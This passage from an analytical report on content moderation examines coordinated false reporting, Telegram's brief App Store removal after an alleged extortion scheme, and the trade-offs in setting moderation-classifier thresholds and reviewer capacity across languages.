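False reports also delay the review of real ones. A team that can review 1,000 reports a day and normally receives 950 will fall behind by 150 a day if a group adds 200 false ones. After a month, a new report waits four and a half days. *Collective Obfuscation and Crowdsourcing* (2022) distinguishes reports meant to harm a person from those meant to make a platform worse at recognising true reports, but one campaign can do both.

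#### Does volume alone remove a post?

Coordinated reporting happens. *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023) cites a case on the Chinese platform Weibo in which celebrities' fans openly organised mass reports of critical posts. *Reporting, Reviewing, and Responding to Harassment on Twitter* (2015), a review of harassment reports about Twitter, describes "false flaggers" who work alone or in groups, by hand or with a script. But neither source tests whether more reports make a platform more likely to remove a permitted post.

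On Reddit, the number of reports alone can trigger moderation if a community's volunteers have set AutoModerator to act at a certain number, as on r/nottheonion. The evidence that volume matters is much weaker for platforms that keep their rules secret. Human Rights Myanmar's reports usually failed, but the group didn't vary how many it sent for each post, so its test can't show whether more reports would have made a difference.

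Yahoo Answers, a former question-and-answer site, had human inspectors check each report and didn't penalise users for wrong ones. *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (2015) found that users who filed more reports also had a larger number upheld, and concluded that most reports were valid. The correlation doesn't establish this, because it would also appear if inspectors rejected half of everyone's reports. Even if most reports were valid, a small organised group could still have misused the system.

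To measure the effect directly, a platform could take a few thousand posts that reviewers had already judged harmless, add between zero and 50 simulated reports to each at random, and record what its systems would do without carrying out the decisions. Any rise in removal decisions would then come from the reports alone.

Twenty respondents to the survey in *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024) warned of malicious reporting. They wanted platforms to check that each report came from a person and wasn't part of a political campaign. Checking for a person wouldn't stop a group of real people, and checking for a campaign requires guessing their motives. Platforms could instead count a burst of reports from connected accounts as one report, and reopen a post that a reviewer has cleared only if someone supplies new information. They shouldn't ignore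 such a burst altogether, because a harassment victim's friends may also report together.

### Telegram and the App Store

On August 3, 2026, Apple removed the messaging app Telegram from its App Store for about 40 minutes. Apple said a review had found child sexual abuse material. It restored the app after Telegram "promptly removed the content and banned the user", according to MacRumors' *Telegram CEO Says Extortionist Manipulated Apple Into App Store Removal* (2026).

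Telegram's chief executive, Pavel Durov, said a "takedown extortionist" had planted AI-altered illegal material in an active public group, where members were unlikely to notice it, and then reported it directly to Apple. He said such people demand money from group owners and attack those who refuse to pay. The Tribune's *'Takedown Extortionist' exploited AI-modified content to trigger Telegram's app store removal* also reports his claim that Telegram had long experience of identifying "coordinated reporting gangs".

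Apple and Telegram agree that the material was on Telegram and that Telegram removed it. Only Durov says that an extortionist put it there and that Apple acted before contacting Telegram. Apple hasn't commented on the extortion claim, and Washenko (2026), in *Telegram CEO says 'takedown extortionist' was responsible*, presents it as Durov's allegation. Durov has an interest in this explanation, since it makes Telegram a victim at a time when critics accuse it of lax moderation. Publishing a ransom demand, with the names removed, would give outsiders some evidence to check.

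Durov argues that the attacker's need to hide the material shows that Telegram's moderation works, but one incident can't establish that. The Indian Express' *Why was Telegram suddenly taken down from Apple’s App Store, then restored?* reports Telegram's figure of more than 337,900 groups and channels removed in 2026 over such material. That figure can't establish it either, because it counts only removals.

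If Durov is right, the report to Apple was accurate and only the motive was malicious. Better checking of reports would have changed nothing, because a reviewer would have found real abuse material. The safeguard has to be a more limited penalty. Apple could give an app's owner an hour to remove the material, and withdraw the app only if the owner fails to. A platform that finds illegal material in a group could likewise remove it and suspend the person who posted it, and close the group only if its owners were involved. This would take away most of an extortionist's power, though a platform would need to act faster against a group that exists to share such material.

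### Lower thresholds or higher ones

Human Rights Myanmar wants platforms to consider documented violence against a group when they set thresholds. In Myanmar, that would presumably mean acting on lower scores. EFF argues for automatic removal only where a company has good reason to trust its system's accuracy, and wants people to decide appeals. Its case rests partly on the disputed 77% figure for Arabic, but it also quotes a 2025 joint declaration in which free-expression experts from the UN and three regional bodies warned that AI moderation can remove too much and erase linguistic diversity.

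People who want fewer posts removed and people who want more removed can both cite Meta's 2025 change in moderation. Facebook removed 11.5 million posts for violence and incitement in the second half of 2024 and 1.4 million in the second half of 2025, according to figures that Human Rights Myanmar took from Meta's reports. If 85% of the earlier removals and 91% of the later ones were correct, Facebook made about 1.6 million fewer wrongful removals but also about 8.5 million fewer correct ones. Those percentages are only illustrative, and Meta publishes no separate figures for Myanmar, where failing to remove a call to violence may do far more harm than elsewhere.

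Changing the threshold can't make up for a weak model. In the Twitter study, no threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any of the eight languages. The best models did rank about half of the hateful tweets in the top 3.2% by score. In 100,000 tweets, about 290 would be hateful, and the 3,200 with the highest scores would include roughly 145 of them. Deleting all 3,200 would remove 21 permitted tweets for every hateful one. If three people checked each of the 3,200, at the study's assumed speed of 100 tweets an hour per person, the work would take 96 hours. At $20 an hour, that would cost about $13 for each hateful tweet.

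This supports the usual arrangement of a low threshold for human review and a high one for automatic deletion, which should give both sides much of what they want. But the arrangement needs enough reviewers. In the researchers' simulation, the number of moderators Twitter reported in 2023 prevented only about a quarter of exposure to hate. Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese remained "effectively unmoderated". Preventing 80% of exposure in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue, and in all eight languages about 7.9%.

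*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* concludes that hate speech persists because of how platforms spend their money, not technical limits. This conclusion is convincing for English and German, but less so for Burmese. The study covered only languages that already had a public hate speech dataset, and a language without one may lack a model that can rank posts well enough.

Limiting harm and keeping legitimate posts visible conflict most sharply when a crisis produces more cases than reviewers can handle. In May 2021 Meta temporarily reduced the visibility of all posts that people had reshared repeatedly, regardless of content. The measure doesn't require software to understand a dialect, and Meta can reverse it. But it also hides eyewitness reports, and some of the Palestinians who complained of reduced reach may have been noticing its effects.

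Better figures would show how much harm each threshold misses and how many posts it wrongly removes, but they wouldn't settle how many wrongful removals are worth accepting to prevent one call to violence. *Think Outside the Data* recommends that regulators require precision and recall instead of accuracy. Trujillo and colleagues compared eight platforms' EU reports, and only Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X gave such figures by language. The EU's rules also cover only its official languages, which don't include Arabic, Hebrew or Burmese.

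Collecting the missing figures is feasible. Thirty-six annotators labelled the 540,000 tweets in the Twitter study, and a platform could commission the same work for each major language and dialect, with extra samples during a crisis. Outside researchers could do it too if they had the kind of access to public posts that Twitter allowed in 2022.
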